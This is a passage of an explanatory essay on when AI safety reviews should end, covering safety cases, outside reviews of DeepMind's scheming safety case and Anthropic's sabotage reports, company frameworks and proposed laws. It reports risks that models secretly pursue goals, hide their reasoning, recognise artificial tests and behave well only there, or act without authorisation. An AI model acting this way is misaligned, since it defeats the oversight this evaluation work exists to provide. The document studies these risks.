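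A second, independent argument lowers the floor. In the AI example, if the second argument also has a 5 per cent chance of being flawed, both fail only 0.25 per cent of the time, and the risk from flaws falls from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 40,000. But two arguments are not independent if both assume the model performed as well as it could in the tests. If there is a 1 per cent chance that one mistake defeats both, the risk stays above 1 in 10,000. The evidence also limits how much confidence a case can give. Kaur, who calculated how little one clean test can prove about rare harms, suggests that a safety case is unsound if its stated confidence exceeds what all its evidence could support, but is not sure the idea would work for real cases.

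### A case written to reach a known answer

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people on board died. BAE Systems had compiled the Nimrod's safety case for the Ministry of Defence over the preceding years. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave examined the safety case in the Nimrod Review of 2009.

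Haddon-Cave found that the people involved had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years. He also found that the work had become an exercise in documenting that assumption. When BAE Systems presented the case as complete, about 40 per cent of the hazards were still open and 30 per cent were unclassified. The case listed the danger of fire in the part where the fire probably began, but rated it improbable. Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have revealed the danger and prevented the accident.

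The Nimrod case would have failed any of the three tests of completeness, since the open hazards were on record. But nobody on the project was willing to conclude that the aircraft might be unsafe. Suppose a team declares every safe system safe, along with 95 per cent of unsafe ones. If a system initially has a 20 per cent chance of being unsafe, a favourable safety case from this team lowers that chance only to 19 per cent.

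Feakins and colleagues use the term "paper safety" for safety cases that serve only to approve a decision already made, and they worry that AI safety cases could become the same. In their view, the argument in AI safety cases tends to be that a model is safe because tests just before release found nothing wrong. Aircraft engine makers, by contrast, also have to show how their decisions throughout the design reduced the danger.

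AI can make the problem worse by producing a fluent answer to every objection. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) warn that a safety case may no longer show that anyone understands the system. They propose testing whether the decision-maker can explain the case, predict what would follow from it, challenge it and revise it. They also propose recording what the decision-maker does not understand. They have designed such tests but not yet given them to anyone.

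### What reviewers found in DeepMind's case

In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. The top claim was that the model could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals of its own. DeepMind argued that the model would need both the stealth of the most capable humans and a basic awareness of its own situation to do this, and that tests showed it lacked at least one of these.

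*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a review in which six outside reviewers each spent about a day a week on the safety case for three months. They praised its clear structure but could not tell whether DeepMind had used it to decide on release or meant it only as research. DeepMind had not defined severe harm, so the reviewers chose their own definition, which included any single incident costing more than $1 billion.

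The reviewers then looked for counterexamples to the claim that severe harm requires great stealth. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes after installing faulty software. Only the CrowdStrike failure meets the reviewers' $1 billion threshold, and both were accidents, so they don't show how easily an AI could do such damage on purpose. Still, one person's mistake can evidently get past ordinary oversight and do enormous damage, which DeepMind's argument assumed wouldn't happen.

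The reviewers judged that the tests moderately supported the claim that the model was bad at DeepMind's stealth tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked such stealth in real use. DeepMind had listed several defeaters itself but still expected the case to hold in the near future. It did not estimate the remaining risk or explain why that risk was acceptable. The reviewers also wanted the case to specify what would invalidate it, because developers are deliberately improving some of the abilities that DeepMind said the model lacked.

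### What METR found in Anthropic's reports

Anthropic has published several risk reports that work much like safety cases. The independent evaluator METR reviewed three of their arguments, in *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) and a review published in May 2026. Sabotage here means harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe.

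| Anthropic's claim | METR's review | Did METR agree? | METR's view of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very low risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | October 2025 | Yes | Strong enough, with three significant issues |
| Very low risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | Yes | Several supporting claims weak |
| Very low risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 or weaker models automating research | May 2026 | Yes | Inadequate |

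Anthropic changed its case in response to some of METR's questions. It first told METR that training had put negligible pressure on Opus 4's written reasoning. Such pressure can teach a model to hide what it is thinking. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

For Opus 4.6, METR asked about a scan for training tasks that rewarded seeking power. The scan had failed on 4 per cent of the tasks, but people at Anthropic had checked those and found nothing more worrying than in the rest. METR downgraded the issue from significant to minor.

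METR also remained uncertain about one of Anthropic's four main supporting claims, that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from its alignment tests. This was because METR thought the model could probably recognise many of the artificial scenarios in those tests, in which case good behaviour there would reveal little.

Anthropic had also relied on a survey in which none of 16 employees thought Opus 4.6 could be made to replace a junior researcher within three months. Five had originally said this was likely or already possible, but changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them. METR couldn't tell how much pressure they had felt.

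METR agreed with the conclusions despite these doubts partly because it had evidence from after the release. It would have been less confident about sabotage if the public had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. On automated research, it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic based on the report alone. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) allowed for changes METR expected Anthropic to make, but still objected that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. A developer about to publish weights cannot wait for evidence from after the release.

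### Did anyone state when criticism would end?

None of METR's three reviews describes a condition for ending the criticism. The review of the pilot report began on 20 August 2025 and covered the draft that Anthropic shared on 26 October. The number of issues fell from 23 in an earlier version of the review to 12 in the final one, but some of those 12 were new, so the drop reflects both fixed issues and newly found ones. The Opus 4.6 review took three weeks. Anthropic revised its report once, METR dropped two significant issues and six minor ones in response, and the exchange ended.

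METR's severity scale could serve as a stopping rule, with review ending when no critical issue remains. An issue is critical on this scale if it is likely to change the report's main conclusion, which is close to the standard in Assurance 2.0. But this rule would have allowed METR to end the pilot review at the earlier version, with six significant issues still open. Lesser doubts can also add up. If each of those six issues had an independent 5 per cent chance of overturning the conclusion, there would be about a 26 per cent chance that at least one would overturn it.

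The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case completed one round, which took four person-months, and do not say how many rounds a review needs. If they had been in closer contact with DeepMind, they might have quickly rejected the case over problems they found very early and asked for the missing information before continuing. That would have saved effort, but DeepMind still would not have learned what a finished case looked like.

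Outside review is also optional. Anthropic kept a general right to veto publication of METR's Opus 4.6 review, though this led only to one minor issue being reworded. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee Anthropic, had the authority to request an outside review of the August 2026 risk report but had not done so.

In older industries, engineers begin a safety case during design and keep revising it until the system goes out of service. An AI developer can do the same for a hosted model, but once it has published the weights, it can no longer withdraw the model in response to a revised safety case.

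## How do AI developers and governments end review before a release?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a written framework for deciding whether a model is safe enough to use or release. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares such frameworks across the industry. They commonly include conditions for halting development and a timetable for tests, for example during training, before deployment and after deployment. A timetable sets when testing starts, but none of the three companies' frameworks defines how much red teaming is enough.

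### What the companies require of themselves

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in force since July relies on risk reports, which cover all the models Anthropic has released and the riskiest ones it uses internally. Anthropic's experts write a draft, colleagues look for weaknesses in it, and outsiders usually comment too. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust afterwards.

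Anthropic publishes these reports every three to six months, not with each new model. If it releases a much more capable model in between, it must publish a separate analysis of that model's risks. If it concludes that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks than earlier models, it has 30 days to publish such an analysis, so the public explanation can come after weeks of internal use. The next full report must also assess whether the decision to use the model internally was reasonable.

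Anthropic must get outside review of a risk report only if two conditions are met. First, the report covers a model that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at competitive cost, or that has helped to double the pace of AI progress. Second, the published version leaves out so much that readers could not judge the risk. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* calls the first condition a very high bar. The Trust can ask for a review in other cases. Anthropic asks reviewers to comment publicly within 30 days of receiving the report, but it may send them the report up to a week after the board and the Trust get it. By then, the executives may already have decided. Anthropic hopes to have outside reviews finished before the board and the Trust consider a report, but does not yet require it.

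Anthropic wants developers to make a "strong argument" that their models will not make catastrophic harm significantly more likely. If a model could help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, the argument should include a strong case that jailbreaks cannot reliably get past the safeguards. Anthropic expects to meet this standard but does not guarantee that it will, and it admits that developers may disagree widely about what makes a good argument.

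The policy's most specific standard for red teaming is Anthropic's goal of making its own red team better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in its bug bounty programmes combined. That comparison would be a useful check on the team's skill. But if bounty hunters found 20 jailbreaks and the internal team found 30, Anthropic would still not know how many jailbreaks both groups had missed, or when either should stop searching.

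Competitors can also affect when Anthropic's review ends. Its earlier policy committed it to reducing its models' risks to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026, arguing that if careful developers pause while others continue, the least careful will set the pace. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay by the person who led the change, points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, but accepts that people could easily read it as a promise to pause unilaterally.

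Under the new policy, the board and the Trust must approve a risk report if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other companies' models pose anyway. Anthropic also promises to delay if it alone has, or will soon have, a model that can automate AI research. The delay would last until Anthropic has a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. A rival's progress could therefore end the delay even if the model is no safer.

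The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two levels of dangerous capability. A High model could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and a Critical model could open new ones. OpenAI does not deploy a High model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and a Critical model also needs such safeguards during development. A Safety Advisory Group of senior staff reviews the safeguards. According to OpenAI, the group may recommend approval, more evaluation or stronger protections, but the company's leadership makes the final decision. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its safety rules, as eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports.

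The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also sets levels of dangerous capability. When a model reaches one, DeepMind writes a safety case, and general release must wait until an internal governance body finds the case adequate.

| Provision | Kind of stopping rule |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's executives find the risk assessment adequate | Signature |
| Anthropic asks outside reviewers to comment within 30 days | Time limit |
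| Anthropic wants a strong argument against catastrophic harm | No unanswered objection |
| OpenAI's safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk | Threshold without a number |
| OpenAI's leadership decides after hearing its advisory group | Signature |
| A DeepMind governance body finds the safety case adequate | No unanswered objection, then a signature |

None of these provisions uses saturation as a stopping rule, and the only threshold has no stated failure rate or confidence level. OpenAI's capability levels are more definite, but they determine when a model needs stronger safeguards, not when testers have looked hard enough for ways around them. In practice, the review ends when employees of the company that profits from the launch approve it.

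### Shorter tests and an irreversible release

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut safety testing of its latest models from months to days. A person who had tested GPT-4 said testers discovered some of its dangerous abilities only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation. Automated tests can run more prompts in a day, but they do not replace an expert who needs weeks to develop a new kind of attack. If the report was right, the launch date was the real stopping rule. OpenAI hosted the models, so it could still withdraw or repair them if it had missed something.

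That summer, OpenAI took the opposite approach with a model whose weights it planned to publish. After one postponement, its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced an indefinite delay for more safety tests. He said that OpenAI did not know how long the tests would take, and that once the weights are out, "they can't be pulled back", according to The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI's Open-Source Model Over Safety*.

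OpenAI then tested what a capable attacker could do with the weights of its model gpt-oss. It trained copies of the model to be as good as possible at dangerous biology and at hacking (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). These copies did worse than o3, a hosted OpenAI model that was itself below the High level. In biology, they were at most slightly more capable than open models already available. OpenAI published the weights on 5 August 2025.

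This decision came closer than most to using a test with a known pass mark, because even a version that experts had deliberately made dangerous had to stay below the High level. However, the result applies to the training methods of 2025, and attackers can keep the weights indefinitely. The comparison with other open models is weaker evidence of safety, because small increases compound. If five developers in turn each publish a model 10 per cent more capable than the last, the fifth model will be 61 per cent more capable than the one they started from, even though each developer can call its own contribution small.

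### OpenAI's three Astra models

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that after a few days of tests it could not rule out that Astra, a model it was still developing, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). OpenAI responded without waiting for proof that the model was dangerous, which put the burden on showing that it was safe. NASA applied the same standard when it brought Starliner home without its crew.

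OpenAI was already dealing with the attack on Hugging Face in July. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says the company paused some of its training for two weeks to improve isolation and monitoring, then continued with smaller runs under stricter controls. It held back some larger runs until higher security standards were in place, rather than until a set date, and restarted the main one on 28 August. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) points out that OpenAI announced a pause only days after Anthropic had insisted that its safety measures were strong enough that it did not need to slow down. Companies looking at similar risks can disagree about when to stop.

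On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical level, the first of its models to do so. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI launched it as GPT-6 Astra two days later, 27 days after first raising the possibility that it might meet that level. OpenAI had added a test of the model's alignment that could block internal use, and had strengthened its monitoring and protection against misuse. It also reported that GPT-6 Astra was much harder to jailbreak than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, although AISI's tests showed that such a model may still be jailbroken within a day.

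OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in stages. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), a limited set of organisations had it first, and paying ChatGPT users and software developers were to follow "in the coming days". OpenAI kept the strongest cyberattack abilities for a small group of trusted testers. It could still withdraw access at any stage, but a stage of a few days reveals little about uncommon problems. A problem that arises about once a month among the first users has only a 15 per cent chance of appearing within five days.

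Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reports that OpenAI held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar", in the words of Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to balance this ability against the risk of unauthorised behaviour. The stopping rule was an internal standard. OpenAI made the decision before any public release, so it had no users to cut off, but it still had the weights, which could be stolen or misused internally. Outsiders cannot tell how far the model fell short because OpenAI has not published a figure for the bar.

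In mid-November, about seven weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. A working review should sometimes lead a developer to hold back one version and release a later one. But each new version is another chance to pass by luck. If each of five flawed versions has a 5 per cent chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 23 per cent. This is a reason to demand more evidence after a failure, as Littlewood and Wright did for the reactor software, though it doesn't mean that GPT-6.2 Astra passed by luck.

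### Anthropic's delay before training

Anthropic's most recent delay came much earlier in a model's development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), argues that the risks of AI depend on developers' choices and that developers should slow down without stopping. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the passage announcing the delay. Anthropic had decided that its next generation of models needed better alignment and security than it could then provide, so it postponed pretraining by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from vast data. No incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) adds that Anthropic would extend the delay if necessary.

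Because the six weeks are a minimum, a safety standard is supposed to determine when the delay ends. Outsiders would need to know that standard to judge whether Anthropic had met it. The delay's timing is a strength, since nobody can steal or misuse a model that does not exist yet. METR's argument that training is hard to reverse supports finishing some of the review before training begins.

Amodei calls a six-week delay very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026) considers it less significant in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. The median estimate from the model used by Lifland's forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, is that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, because Anthropic's other research continues. The group thinks this estimate is slightly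 too low. Amodei and Lifland may both be right, since a delay can put a company at a large disadvantage without slowing the technology much. How much safer the delay makes the next model depends on what Anthropic's security and alignment teams achieve during it.

Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait. After training a model that "advances the frontier", it will not use the model for two weeks in research meant to make future models more capable. Amodei proposes that the law should require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, which a qualified agency could extend. The aim is to prevent AI models from building their own successors without people understanding what is happening. Lifland estimates how far such waits would postpone two milestones:

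| Wait after each new model | Full automation of AI research | Automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks later | about 4 weeks later |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months later | about 3.5 to 5 months later |

These are medians from very uncertain forecasts. The second row also assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers even small improvements. The 14-day wait has a larger effect than the six-week delay because it applies to each new model in turn.

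The 14-day wait is a stopping rule based only on time. It ends whatever reviewers have found, unless Anthropic chooses to extend it. Some risks remain during the wait, because someone could steal the model and the wait covers only its use in capabilities research. But it prevents a hidden flaw from influencing the next model while reviewers are still studying the current one.

### Reviewers inside the company

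Outside evaluators used to receive a nearly finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst risks also depend as much on the company as on the model, for example on whether the company's monitors cover every internal use. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to give outside evaluators access similar to what employees have.

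Anthropic started with METR, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff now work in Anthropic's offices, with company equipment and access to internal tools. Under the terms in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), METR publishes its own results. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto the results, a power it had over METR's review of the Opus 4.6 risk report. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture, and wants evaluators to be financially independent of the companies they assess.

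METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions and explain which findings depended on them. Readers therefore know where the gaps are, but they have to trust METR's judgement because other critics cannot check the redacted evidence for mistakes. The lack of outside checking matters more because METR thought much of that evidence could support several interpretations.

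OpenAI chose Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire for its first embedded assessments, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research is sending six people for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will investigate whether training encourages models to undermine their developers' control, whether tests can bring out this behaviour, whether it happens in internal use, and whether anyone could detect it in the models' reasoning. Apollo Research may publicly explain the limits on its work.

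*Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports Apollo Research's claim that OpenAI narrowed an AI safety pilot. Researchers at Nightingale, an AI safety group, said narrowing the pilot could prevent a definite finding.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot, starting in early December, in which Transluce staff will examine how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks. They will have access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and can read the models' unedited reasoning. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access and may ask for redactions. Transluce accepts no payment and will disclose which requests OpenAI refused. It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI has not released, which are the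 ones where a warning before release would be most useful. OpenAI's board-level Safety and Security Committee will receive the full report.

Critics say OpenAI has not kept its promise of employee-like access. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Nightingale's founder, Sydney Von Arx, objects that the assessors' access is very narrow. Von Arx says only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees and none can read the company's internal messages. Talking to staff matters because employees can point out what an outsider has overlooked. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to more people. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of partners but agrees that the pilot falls short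 of what Altman pledged in September. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

None of these evaluators can block a release, because each company's executives still make the final decision. Transluce can take disagreements about its access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the board committee, much as a NASA engineer can appeal to a higher level. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such assessments may achieve little if they have little influence on real decisions. It proposes that developers make specific safety claims for evaluators to confirm or refute. The review would then also have a natural end, when the evaluators have reached a verdict on each claim. If a six-week contract ends first, they should report which claims remain unsettled, so that nobody mistakes the end of the contract for approval.

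### What governments require

The US government has intervened in model releases without a public standard for them. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 gradually, with officials approving access customer by customer. An executive order that month called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models for up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) notes that the order disclaims any licensing requirement. But on 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. Anthropic could withdraw and restore them within 19 days because it hosted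 them. The same export controls would have had much less effect on models with published weights.

The 30-day maximum protects developers from an endless review, as the FDA's target dates protect drug companies, but it does not guarantee a minimum amount of testing. The FDA also tells companies what evidence it expects, whereas the administration was still refusing to release information about its framework by early November, according to The Information. Without that information, developers cannot tell what would satisfy the reviewers sooner, and the public does not know what a model had to do to pass.

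The European Union has come closer to setting a minimum. Its 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can follow voluntarily to show that they comply with the AI Act, calls for giving evaluators adequate time. For most evaluations, the code's example of adequate time is at least 20 working days. That is longer than the "days" in the Financial Times report, but it measures effort and does not specify what the evaluators must find. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the company's duties under the AI Act. OpenAI keeps it separate from the *Preparedness Framework*, which may define catastrophic risk differently and sometimes goes further than the law requires.

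Congress is considering stronger rules. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three proposals, none of which had become law by 4 December. All three would create a regulator within the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released, so someone outside the company would make the final decision. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to others. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

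Amodei also wants the government to be able to block both releases and internal uses that pose an unacceptable risk. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they start training a frontier model or using one internally, and agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models. Amodei proposes a well-defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland supports the power to block but doubts that any process can avoid disputed judgements, because the science of risk assessment is too immature. He still prefers government decisions to letting companies weigh the risks and benefits of their own work.

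### Should a review have a fixed length?

The best argument for a fixed review period is that anyone can check whether a developer followed it. A regulator can enforce a 60-day wait if it knows when the model was ready and when the company began to use it, but to enforce a rule that safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" a risk, it has to win an argument with the people who built them. A fixed period also prevents a company from cutting review short by moving up the launch date, and it gives reviewers time to find the kind of flaw that took GPT-4's testers two months. If the law applies the period to every developer, no company falls behind its competitors by waiting, which answers Anthropic's objection to pausing alone, at least within one country.

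But nobody learns anything just by waiting. Suppose each round of review takes two weeks and the chances are the same as in the earlier four-round example. In the last column, a tenth of the initial risk is again in a blind spot.

| Length of wait | Clean rounds | Chance of a flaw, no blind spot | Chance of a flaw, with the blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| No wait | 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 14 days | 1 | 11.1% | 12.1% |
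| 60 days | 4 | 1.5% | 3.8% |
| 90 days | 6 | 0.4% | 2.8% |

Most of the benefit comes from the first two months. If there is a blind spot, the third month reduces the risk by only one percentage point, and a different testing method would be a better use of the time. If the company does not use the wait, the chance of a flaw stays at 20 per cent in every row.

Companies can also comply with a fixed review period without giving reviewers much chance to examine the model they release. If the period starts before the model is final, reviewers may spend most of it on a version the company never releases. A rule could restart the period whenever the developer retrains the model, but this would discourage late repairs, including good ones. A company might also divide a large advance into several small ones, none of which counts as a new frontier model. If the rule covered every small improvement,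 as Lifland's forecast assumes, harmless updates would wait as long as dangerous ones.

A minimum wait can easily become the usual wait. FDA reviewers approved many drugs just before their deadlines, and a developer whose model becomes eligible for release on day 60 will want to launch that day. Amodei's proposal partly deals with this by allowing an agency to extend the wait, but the agency would need a reason, which the company would dispute. Lifland recommends longer waits and limits on computing power for AI research, because he does not think companies' safety cases are yet a sound basis for deciding how fast to go. Such limits are easier to verify than a safety case, but they slow all the research they cover, whether or not a particular model is dangerous.
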